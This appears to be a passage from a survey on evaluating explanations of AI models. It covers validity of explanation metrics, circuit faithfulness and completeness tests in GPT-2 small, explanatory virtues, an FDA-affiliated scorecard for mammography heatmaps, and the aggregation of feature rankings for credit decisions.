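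Li and colleagues then put the ten reliable measures into a multitrait-multimethod table. Measures of faithfulness correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, but with measures of readability at only 0.0 to 0.3, so the researchers concluded that the two properties are distinct.

Faithfulness and readability are probably separate properties, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because no method in it measures both. Every faithfulness measure changes the model's internal numbers, and every readability measure compares embeddings. The low correlations could therefore come from the difference in method, and part of the 0.5 could come from using the same method. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found higher agreement between measures that make the same kind of change or record its effect in the same way.

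Their results give much stronger support to a different distinction, between input and output readability. The angle measure uses the same calculation for both, yet input and output scores correlate below 0.15, and each agrees far more with the matching human ratings than with the others. This distinction meets Campbell and Fiske's second and third conditions, although neither Co-12 nor VXAI includes it.

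However, someone could treat the input and output sides as two methods of measuring one property, readability. The correlation below 0.15 would then count as a failure of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske knew about this ambiguity, and rearranged the social intelligence data to show that traits and methods can be swapped. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) list three limitations of the original table: the blurred boundary between traits and methods, the lack of formal tests, and the use of correlations that contain measurement error. Better statistics can fix the last two, but researchers have to decide what they mean by a property before they can interpret the table.

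Saifullah and colleagues compared metrics only with others of the same property. They suggest that high correlations can increase confidence in an evaluation and can also reveal redundant metrics. Which of these applies depends on how independent the methods are. On the card proposed by Gipiškis and Kurasova, researchers would report a new metric's correlation with related metrics. To show that properties are separate, they would also have to report correlations with metrics of other properties.

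### Six ratings on one questionnaire

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested people's ratings instead of computed measures. They compared two ways of explaining why an AI model had judged a product review fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other gave a short list of reasons written by ChatGPT, such as the reviewer mentioning both a gift for a daughter and one for a son.

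The researchers recruited 192 people online and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. Each of the remaining 166 saw six reviews with both explanations, which gave 996 sets of ratings. Thirteen questions covered six qualities: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort). Participants answered each question on a five-point scale that ran from one explanation to the other.

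Naveed and colleagues then checked whether the questions measured six different things. They assessed convergent validity using the average variance extracted, which is the share of variation in the answers explained by the intended quality. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, above the usual minimum of 0.50. Reliability was also acceptable, at 0.71 to 0.88.

Discriminant validity was insufficient. One test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, requires the square root of a quality's average variance extracted to exceed its correlation with every other quality. The square roots were 0.87 for satisfaction and 0.84 for understandability, but the two qualities correlated at 0.99. The 0.99 figure is corrected for measurement error, and the raw scores would correlate at about 0.86.

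The other test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT:

HTMT = average correlation between questions on different qualities / typical correlation between questions on the same quality

A ratio near 1 means that answers to a question about trust predict answers to one about satisfaction nearly as well as answers to another satisfaction question would. The usual limit is 0.85 to 0.90. Among the five qualities other than cognitive load, all ten ratios were between 0.88 and 0.99. The ratios for cognitive load were between 0.21 and 0.36.

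Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every specific judgment. Edward Thorndike suspected one in 1920, when he found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The questionnaire makes a halo effect likely here because participants compared the same two formats on every question, so anyone who preferred written reasons could choose them each time.

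The result for cognitive load may also come from the questionnaire. The two questions about cognitive load were the only ones where choosing an explanation counted against it ("more mentally demanding"). If some participants overlooked this and kept choosing their favourite, cognitive load would have looked like a separate quality even if it wasn't. The study used only one method, so it can't rule this out.

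Naveed and colleagues also use "convergent validity" in a weaker sense than Campbell and Fiske did. Asking two similar questions on one questionnaire is close to making the same measurement twice, and Campbell and Fiske would call agreement between the answers reliability.

Participants clearly favoured the written reasons on all six qualities, with average ratings of 0.83 to 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2. Naveed and colleagues say that each quality independently supports this result, but the results for five of the six overlap so much that they are closer to one result than to five separate ones. The study did not assess correctness.

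Li and colleagues found that two computed properties vary separately across concepts, but this doesn't show that people can rate trust separately from satisfaction. The halo in the review study comes from people's judgments, so it is no reason to expect overlap between computed metrics, which don't depend on a rater's general impression of an explanation.

### Whether to merge properties that move together

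Naveed and colleagues analyzed the six qualities separately and called any differences between them provisional. They kept the qualities separate because each scale was reliable and had acceptable convergent validity, and because earlier research treats them as different in meaning and useful for designing explanations. The first reason doesn't show that the qualities are separate, because five scales that all measured a general preference would also pass the reliability and convergent validity checks.

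The second reason is a good one, because scores can correlate in one sample without measuring the same property. For example, of the two rules for the bank's approvals in the first section, the shorter (income) had a fidelity of 75% and the longer (income or savings) 100%, so length and fidelity correlate perfectly in this sample of two. If we add a third rule, "approve if the applicant has income and a good credit history", which also has two conditions but a fidelity of only 50%, the correlation drops to 0.

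Campbell and Fiske describe a similar case among people. In ratings of trainee psychologists, self-rated assertiveness correlated at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. This was slightly higher than the correlation between self-ratings and teammates' ratings of either trait alone. Campbell and Fiske still regarded assertiveness and talkativeness as different traits that ought to correlate, and treated the result as a problem to investigate.

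This argument has a limit, because if no correlation could count against a distinction, social intelligence would still be on the list. Researchers who defend a distinction should be able to describe explanations for which the two scores would differ, and then test some. For the fake reviews, they could include explanations that are clear but obviously wrong, which people should understand but not trust. They could also add a second method, such as asking participants to predict the model's next decision.

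Xiao and colleagues examined experts' ratings of computer-written summaries for coherence (here, how well the parts of a summary fit together) and relevance. One expert's ratings of the two qualities correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as strongly as different experts' ratings of the same quality (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues also advise researchers to re-examine the definitions, the instructions to raters and the test material first, and to consider a different set of qualities only if that fails.

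Until such tests succeed, it seems best to keep the separate names but count overlapping scores as one piece of evidence, because researchers can combine two scores later but can't recover them from a merged score. The same approach would suit correctness and completeness, which Dembinsky and colleagues merged on conceptual grounds. A multitrait-multimethod table could test that merger if the two properties were measured by separate calculations. Using the same metric for both would make them correlate by construction.

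## Properties for mechanistic explanations: circuits and explanatory virtues

Most of the explanations discussed so far show which inputs mattered to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its output by finding what its internal parts do. Many of their explanations are circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that the researchers say produce a particular behaviour. Some also count the connections between components, called edges, as parts of a circuit.

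Researchers test circuits by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no useful information about the input. Ablation is a deletion test on the model's internal components, and as with deletion tests on inputs, the tester has to choose the replacement value.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

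GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with different names, and looked for heads whose replacement changed the answer. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps:

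- duplicate token heads detect that a name has already appeared;
- S-inhibition heads steer the next group away from the repeated name;
- name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Two more classes help detect the repetition. There are also negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which copy the name when the main name movers are disabled.

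To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing the head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated. They did not set the outputs to 0 because later components may rely on a head's usual output, and zeros gave noisy results. They left the MLP layers, the network's other main components, running throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. The circuit therefore explains only the attention heads' contribution to the task.

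Write F(C) for the average logit difference when the circuit C runs alone and F(M) for that of the whole model. K is a set of components from the circuit, and v is a single component. The three criteria are:

faithfulness: abs(F(M) − F(C)) should be small

completeness: abs(F(C without K) − F(M without K)) should be small for every K

minimality: abs(F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)) should be large, for each v, for at least one K

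Faithfulness here means that the circuit does the task as well as the model. This is similar to sufficiency and to the preservation check, which Co-12 lists under output-completeness. Completeness means that the circuit and the model still match after the tester disables the same parts in both.

### Faithful but incomplete

A small network can show why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose the bank computes its loan score with four components, starting from 0.2:

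| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reader | passes the applicant's income and savings answers to the next two components |
| Income | adds 0.6 if she has income |
| Savings | adds 0.6 if she has savings and the income component has added nothing |
| History | adds 0.2 if she has a good credit history |

This gives every applicant the same score as the loan formula. The savings component is a backup. For the applicant with all four features, income adds 0.6, savings adds nothing, history adds 0.2, and the total is 1.0.

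In this example, ablating a component sets its output to 0. A researcher proposes a circuit made up of the reader, income and history components. On its own, the circuit scores 1.0, the same as the full network, so it is perfectly faithful. When the researcher ablates the income component in both, the circuit's score falls to 0.4, while the network's stays at 1.0 because the savings component takes over. This gap of 0.6 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

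Adding the savings component closes the gap, and all four components then pass the minimality test. Savings passes because, with income already removed, removing savings lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4. A postcode component that never added anything to the score would fail for every K.

Later researchers often rescale faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is any measure of performance and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The circuit "reader, income" scores 0.8, so its ratio is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. Without subtracting the empty circuit's score, the ratio would be 0.8 for this circuit and 0.2 for the empty one. The ratio exceeds 1 if a circuit outperforms the model and is negative if it does worse than the empty circuit.

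### Where the circuit fell short

The 26 heads scored within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, reaching 87% of its performance. If the empty circuit favoured neither name, the ratio would also be about 0.87.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers to check that they had missed none, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and they discovered eight other heads doing the copying. They suspect the backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

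The 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to test completeness on each. The researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then used a greedy search, which built up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not make sense of most of them.

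In the minimality test, every component in the circuit changed performance by at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some K. This standard is lenient, because the tester may pick a different K for each component and 1% is a logit difference of only 0.036.

They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, among others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so ranking the two by faithfulness alone would favor the circuit that omits heads the researchers knew to matter. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but under the greedy search the two circuits did about equally badly.

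The faithfulness formula also compares averages, so errors can cancel. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 1 on the first and 5 on the second, both average 3 and the gap is 0.

None of the three criteria tests whether the heads play the roles the explanation gives them. A researcher could identify the right 26 heads, describe half of them wrongly and still get the same scores. Wang and colleagues tested the roles in separate experiments. For example, they checked whether a name fed into a name mover head came out among the five words the head favoured most. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

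They also used the roles to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When an extra sentence about Mary meant that both names were repeated, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This supports the description of the mechanism, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

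### From criteria to statistical tests

How large a gap is too large? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced that judgement with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the tester removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
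- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the tester has added at random.

The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a network, so the true circuit is known for both.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | reverse a sequence; compute the proportion of x's | pass | pass | pass |
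| Induction | continue a pattern that appeared earlier | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | give the next variable name in a Python function's documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | give the right name | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | end a war that began in 1973 in a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy networks, and the last two come from GPT-2 small. Circuits from more realistic networks did worse, but six circuits are too few to establish a trend.

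Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence that a circuit is good. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is good, so a bad circuit can pass when there is too little data to reject it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens.

Failing the equivalence test can also mean little, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the sentences and 3 below it on the other half passes. The indirect-object circuit's failure is therefore compatible with its 87%, since the two results measure different things.

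The findings on minimality seem to conflict more directly. Wang and colleagues found that every component mattered, while Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the same circuit's edges, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, with little effect. Part of the difference is that one team removed heads and the other edges. But the two tests also treat backups in opposite ways. In the bank's network, removing the savings component alone changes nothing for our applicant, so a test that removes one part at a time marks it as unnecessary, while the 2022 completeness criterion requires the circuit to include it. A circuit with a working backup may be unable to satisfy both, so a researcher who reports "complete" from one paper and "minimal" from the other should check whether the two criteria are compatible.

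Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, in which a circuit only had to be more faithful than random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. The team concludes that the published circuits are far from ideal but also far from random, which seems a fair reading of both sets of results.

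### How the ablation changes the score

Testers can ablate a component by setting its output to 0, by using its average output, or by using its output on a similar input with a few words changed. The bank's network shows how much this matters. Suppose all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. The average outputs are then 0.3 for the income component, 0.15 for savings and 0.1 for history, and the empty circuit scores 0.75 instead of 0.2. These are the ratios for the applicant with all four features:

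| Circuit | Ratio with zeros | Ratio with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Reader, income | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Reader, income, savings | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Reader, income, history | 1 | 1.6 |
| All four components | 1 | 1 |

The circuit that lacks the backup looks perfect with zeros but overshoots with averages, because the missing savings component then contributes its average of 0.15 even though this applicant's income component is working. Both columns are valid, since zeros show what happens when a component contributes nothing and averages show what happens when it behaves as it would for a typical applicant.

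Taking the replacement values from a different applicant can produce odder results. Suppose she lacks only income, her savings component adds 0.6, and her score is also 1.0. If the tester replaces every component's output with hers, the score stays at 1.0 and the ratio is undefined because its denominator is 0. If the tester replaces only the savings component's output, the score rises to 1.6, so replacing one output changes the score more than replacing all of them.

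Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They changed key words in a sentence to similar ones, such as the year 1973 to 1901, and replaced the outputs of the ablated parts with those from the changed sentence. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the whole model this way did less harm than ablating the circuit alone. The pattern disappeared when they used zeros as the replacement outputs. It may arise because ablating only the circuit mixes outputs from two different sentences, as in the bank's network, but they did not test this. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to establish the circuit's quality.

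### Scoring circuits in 2026

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to find circuits by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A cheap attribution method first cuts these to 3,000, and the program then removes as many more as it can while keeping the circuit faithful. The faithfulness score is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word are from the model's. KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. This score is the ratio above with m = −KL, since the model's divergence from itself is 0. Unlike the ratio for logit differences, it cannot exceed 1, so favouring the right name more strongly than the model does will not raise a circuit's score.

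The program is rewarded for a high f, so a high f alone might only show that it has learned to exploit the score. Khadka therefore added three checks and applied them to circuits for seven behaviours on which the program had not trained:

| Check | What the tester does | Ideal result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | removes the circuit from the model and computes f for the rest | about 0 | −0.05 to 0.04 |
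| Specificity | computes f for a random circuit of the same size | about 0 | 0.00 each time |
| Component recovery | counts how many components from earlier research are in the circuit | all | all for four behaviours, 7 of 8 and 11 of 12 for two |

The seventh behaviour, naming a country's capital, had no published circuit for comparison.

These results are good, but the checks are easier to pass than their names suggest. Necessity is the completeness test run for only one K, the whole circuit. In the bank's network, removing "reader, income, history" leaves a savings component that receives no information, so the score falls to 0.2 and the circuit passes the necessity check perfectly. Only removing income alone reveals that the circuit is missing the backup.

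Comparison with random circuits that contain 90% of a model's edges is a weak test of specificity, because the MechRL circuits had at most 1,175 edges. Component recovery counts only the previously identified components that a circuit includes, so the entire model would get a perfect score. It also measures agreement with other researchers' findings, which Nauta and colleagues class as coherence when the comparison is between explanation methods. The failures of published circuits in 2024 are a reason for caution about relying on such agreement.

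Circuits of similar faithfulness can differ greatly in size. On the indirect-object task, MechRL kept 1,123 edges with an f of 0.96. ACDC, an older program that tests edges one at a time, kept 211 with an f of 0.90. EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, needed 1,000 to reach 0.91. Khadka calls the number of edges "minimality", a third use of the word and the closest to compactness. The count doesn't distinguish useless edges from backups, so the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the best.

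Khadka excluded induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small could be found only with about 16,000 candidate edges. The induction circuit that did best in the 2024 tests came from a toy network, so its success is not evidence that a larger model contains a small induction circuit.

A circuit may also depend on the wording of the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for indirect-object circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's edges on one kind of sentence and scored them on others. With edge attribution patching, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the circuit for two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on its own kind of sentence, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit for three-person sentences scored −0.85 on its own kind. A circuit found on sentences about letters scored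 0.42 on the two-person sentences, higher than the 0.07 of the circuit found on those sentences.

Circuits with scores this low provide little evidence about whether GPT-2 uses one mechanism for all these sentences, because the method may have failed to find a good circuit of that size for any of them. EAP-IG reached 0.91 on the same task with about 3% of the edges, but in a different study that ranked edges differently, so the two scores can't be compared.

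### Virtues from the philosophy of science

Two different mechanistic explanations of the same model can both pass the tests. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two accounts of how one network performs an algebraic task, which looked valid separately but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turned to philosophers of science, who have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the evidence.

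Their Explanatory Virtues Framework starts with four conditions for counting as a mechanistic explanation at all. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a chain of causes without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. The virtues then help to choose among explanations that meet these conditions. They come from four sources:

- A Bayesian account, which treats a good explanation as one that raises our confidence in the right way. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) worked out its list of values.
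- Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories.
- David Deutsch's view that a good explanation is hard to vary, together with Karl Popper's demand that it be falsifiable.
- Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's nomological account, in which an explanation derives the event from a general law.

| Virtue | Source | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Bayesian, Kuhn | makes the observed data probable | P(data given E) |
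| Co-explanation | Bayesian | links observations to one another | log[P(all data given E) / product of P(each item given E)] |
| Precision | Bayesian | makes narrow, risky predictions | expected log P(data given E) |
| Unification | Bayesian, Kuhn | the part of precision that comes from linking observations | precision minus the expected fit to single items |
| Prior | Bayesian | fits the background theory | P(E given background) |
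| Consistency | Kuhn | contains no contradiction | none needed |
| Simplicity | Kuhn | is short or posits little | number of entities, description length or shortest program |
| Fruitfulness | Kuhn | predicts new data | P(new data given E) |
| Hard to vary | Deutsch | any small change makes it worse | local maximum of log accuracy − complexity |
| Lawfulness | Hempel and Oppenheim | appeals to general laws | none |

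Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose disabling one attention head harms a model on two tasks. Under one explanation, the tasks are unrelated and each harm has a probability of 0.5, so the probability of both is 0.25. Under another, the head does the same job in both tasks, so disabling it harms both or neither, each with a probability of 0.5. Each harm alone is equally probable under the two explanations, but the pair is twice as probable under the second. The second explanation's co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit, compared with 0 for the first.

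Some of these virtues overlap by definition. The logarithm of accuracy is the sum of co-explanation and "descriptiveness", the fit to each observation taken alone, so any two of the three determine the third. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their virtues are not completely independent.

Philosophers also disagree about how to classify some of these virtues. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) places unification among virtues of coverage, whereas Keas's well-known 2018 classification calls it aesthetic. The difference matters because Ayonrinde and Jaburi want only virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, and it is not obvious that aesthetic virtues do.

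### Four methods and their ratings

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four methods on whether they take each virtue into account well, moderately or poorly:

| Method | Causal chain | General laws | Other strengths | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering: groups inputs or internal states and treats each group alike | poor | poor | falsifiable; the number of clusters sets the simplicity | seldom accurate for complex models; outliers can mislead it |
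| Sparse autoencoders: split a network's activity into more distinct features | moderate | poor | check accuracy and simplicity; reuse one set of features for all inputs | easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the output |
| Circuit analysis | good | poor | falsifiable; tests faithfulness under interventions | little unification or co-explanation |
| Compact proofs | good | moderate | reward accuracy and simplicity directly | nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models |

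Compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, use an explanation to prove a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. Suppose we want to prove that the bank approves all twelve kinds of applicant with income or savings. Without an explanation, we can run the model on all twelve. With the explanation "income or savings adds 0.6 and nothing subtracts", one calculation is enough, because 0.2 + 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. The explanation "income adds 0.6 and nothing subtracts" is also true, but with it we can prove approval for only eight of the twelve. Because it leaves out savings as the backup, its guarantee covers a third fewer applicants, so an incomplete explanation gets a weaker guarantee without a separate test for completeness.

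Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws are neglected virtues. Researchers usually study one circuit for one task, and their criteria don't favour explanations that reuse parts across tasks. Induction heads are a promising exception, since they seem to serve many tasks within a model. Without links between tasks, a catalogue of a network's features may not explain how those features develop or interact.

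This criticism fits the circuit criteria well, because all three concern one behaviour at a time. Whether researchers neglect simplicity is less clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe completeness and minimality as ways of encouraging simplicity, but completeness usually makes a circuit larger, as the savings component did.

### Metrics and matters of judgement

P(data given E) can serve as a metric only if the explanation E assigns probabilities to the data. A circuit does, because a tester can run it and read off its predictions. A verbal account such as "these heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name" must first be translated into probabilities, which takes human judgement. Khadka automated only the search for circuits and left the interpretation of each component to people.

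Accuracy and fruitfulness are the easiest properties to measure. Researchers test accuracy on the sentences they used to find a circuit, and fruitfulness on new ones. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric, testing on new data of the same kind earns a moderate rating for fruitfulness, and the top rating requires data chosen to make the explanation fail. The sentences with both names repeated come close to meeting that requirement.

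Simplicity has three formulas, which can disagree. The first counts the entities an explanation posits, but the count depends on what we treat as an entity. The indirect-object explanation posits 26 if we count heads, seven if we count classes and three if we count the main steps. Description length avoids this problem but depends on the code used to write the explanation. The length of the shortest program that produces the explanation depends less on such choices, but no procedure can compute it in general. In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues found in 2024 that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features gave a principled way to choose their size and discouraged needless splitting of features.

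The prior depends on what a researcher already believes. Lawfulness has no formula, so a reader has to decide whether a regularity is a law or a coincidence. The ratings of the four methods are also judgements. The rubric describes each level in words, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it makes their ratings reproducible, which other people could test by rating the same methods independently. Most of the levels concern what a method rewards. A good rating for accuracy means that users of the method check accuracy, but a circuit can still fail that check.

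The virtues also have no set weights. A complete record of every calculation in a network is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as a good explanation because it isn't simple. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that a conspiracy theorist may value co-explanation too highly relative to simplicity. Both judgments are reasonable, but neither can be reached just by counting how many virtues an explanation has.

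The formula for hard-to-vary explanations is an exception, because it subtracts complexity from log accuracy, and both can be measured in bits. The earlier rule "approve if the applicant has income" is right for twelve of the sixteen kinds of applicant. If it gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.75, its log accuracy over one applicant of each kind is 12 × log₂ 0.75 + 4 × log₂ 0.25, or about −13 bits. The rule "income or savings" is always right, so it can give each prediction a probability of 1, for a log accuracy of 0. In a simple code, the extra condition adds 3 bits of complexity, two to name one of four features and one to choose between "and" and "or". The longer rule therefore scores about 10 bits higher. The formula thus determines how much extra fidelity justifies an added condition, which the 1995 list for rule extraction left open.

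The answer depends on the amount of data as well as the code. With three typical applicants, the longer rule would save only about 2.4 bits, which is less than its extra length adds, so the shorter rule would score better.

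## Reporting or combining the scores: mammography and credit scoring

Researchers can weigh accuracy against complexity when they measure both in bits, but most properties have no common unit. Anyone choosing an explanation method therefore has to read the scores side by side or combine them by some rule. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores separately, for medical devices. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines them, mainly for credit decisions.

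### A scorecard for medical imaging

Lago and three co-authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They propose four criteria:

| Their name | Closest Co-12 property | Question | Test on mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | continuity | Do similar images get similar explanations? | change the radiation dose or rotate the image |
| Plausibility | coherence | Does the explanation agree with the medical ground truth? | compare the heatmap with the lesion's location |
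| Fidelity | correctness | Does it reflect how the model works? | randomize the model's layers, or mask the most highlighted region |
| Usefulness | context | Does it help a doctor do the task? | none |

A manufacturer would report the results on a card. One part describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the manufacturer validated it. The other part gives the scores for each criterion, with no total.

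To demonstrate the criteria, Lago and colleagues compared two kinds of heatmap on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Eigen CAM highlights the main patterns in a network's internal activity. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to measure how much each contributes to the output. The network had learned to find lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breast tissue, and it perfectly distinguished images with these lesions from images without lesions. The test images had 5 mm lesions, so that the network would make some mistakes. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with patients.

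When Lago and colleagues changed the dose or the rotation, the network's accuracy remained stable but the similarity between heatmaps fluctuated noticeably. Their example rotation is 50 degrees, much more than a patient's movement would cause. Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM. Lago and colleagues think this is because Eigen CAM captures broad patterns across the image and can miss a small lesion.

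Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. The network's accuracy fell when the researchers masked the region that Ablation CAM highlighted most, but not when they masked Eigen CAM's region. Randomizing the layers reduced accuracy whichever heatmap they were testing, so that drop could not distinguish the two methods.

One of their examples is harder to interpret. After they masked the highlighted region, the heatmap changed a lot but the network's prediction stayed the same, and they count this as a sign of higher fidelity. The unchanged prediction would lower the heatmap's score on a deletion check, and the change in the heatmap would lower its score on a continuity test. The change could still accurately reflect the network's behavior, like the jump in the Shapley values when our loan applicant lost her savings, but the masked mammogram alone doesn't show whether it does.

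### The order of the tests

Lago and colleagues want testers to check consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and to involve doctors only if a method passes all three. This saves doctors' time, but it could filter out truthful explanations. They give the example of a classifier that recognises sick patients from patient information in the image background. A truthful heatmap would fail the plausibility check before anyone tested its fidelity. A radiologist making a diagnosis might not need that heatmap, but the developer would lose the evidence that the classifier is flawed.

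They did not measure usefulness, because that requires medical professionals. For example, doctors could do the same task with and without the explanations, to see whether the explanations make them more accurate or faster. The three computed scores can't replace such a study, because they would not detect that an explanation slows people down. In one experiment that Lago and colleagues cite, people took 140% longer on average to process a detailed graph explanation, while ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down.

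The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), includes a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy. It sets no passing scores and leaves developers to justify thresholds for each application. It acknowledges that a loss of accuracy in the fidelity tests may have causes other than a change in the model's reasoning.

The FDA also offers software for evaluating heatmaps in medical imaging as one of its regulatory science tools. According to its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, manufacturers may use such tools in their submissions, but the agency has not qualified them or evaluated their suitability for any specific use. The four criteria therefore remain a proposal by FDA researchers, and manufacturers do not have to report them.

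Even so, some published work does less than the proposal requires. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, included 14 studies, five of which evaluated their explanations only qualitatively.

### Combining explanations of credit decisions

Chatterjee and colleagues use scores to build a new explanation out of existing ones. They start with LIME, SHAP and ANCHOR, which looks for a rule that nearly always guarantees the same prediction. They convert ANCHOR's rule into importance numbers by giving a feature more importance the fewer customers meet the rule's condition on it. Their procedure has four steps:

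1. Each method ranks the features by importance for one decision.
2. Three metrics score each ranking.
3. A formula called TOPSIS turns each method's three scores into one weight.
4. A weighted sum of the rankings gives the combined ranking.

For step 3, TOPSIS rescales the scores and notes the best and worst values that any of the methods achieved on each metric. If S⁺ is a method's distance from the best values and S⁻ its distance from the worst, then

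weight = S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻)

A method scores 1 if it is best on every metric and 0 if it is worst on every metric. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the three metrics equal weight because they saw no consensus on any other weighting.

In step 4, each method adds its weight times 1/r² to a feature's score, where r is the rank it gives that feature. Suppose one method has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the loan features in the order income, savings, credit history, postcode. Another has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them credit history, income, savings, postcode. Income gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.70, credit history gets 0.47, savings 0.19 and postcode 0.06. The combined ranking is income, credit history, savings, postcode, which neither method produced. It gives only the features' order, so a refused applicant could not tell from it whether a feature counted for or against her.

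### What the three metrics measure

The faithfulness metric is a form of single deletion that uses 1/r as a feature's importance. It has the same weakness on the loan model as before, giving the Shapley values a correlation of −0.44 if income and savings tie for first place.

To measure stability, Chatterjee and colleagues fit the explanation method once to the original training data and once to a noisy copy, then correlate the two rankings it produces for the same case. To make the noise realistic, they swap some of a customer's values with those of similar customers. This test measures how much an explanation depends on the data used to set up the explanation method. It isn't quite a test of continuity, because the input being explained stays the same.

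The complexity metric, where lower is better, is

complexity = (Σ 1/rᵢ) × log(d + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × standard deviation of the ranks)

where d is the number of features. If a ranking has no ties, its ranks are the numbers from 1 to d in some order, so the result is always the same. With four features, it is 5.23 for every possible order. An explanation in which one feature dominates gets the same score as one in which all four matter almost equally. Only ties can change the score, and ANCHOR produces many of them because every feature outside its rule has an importance of 0.

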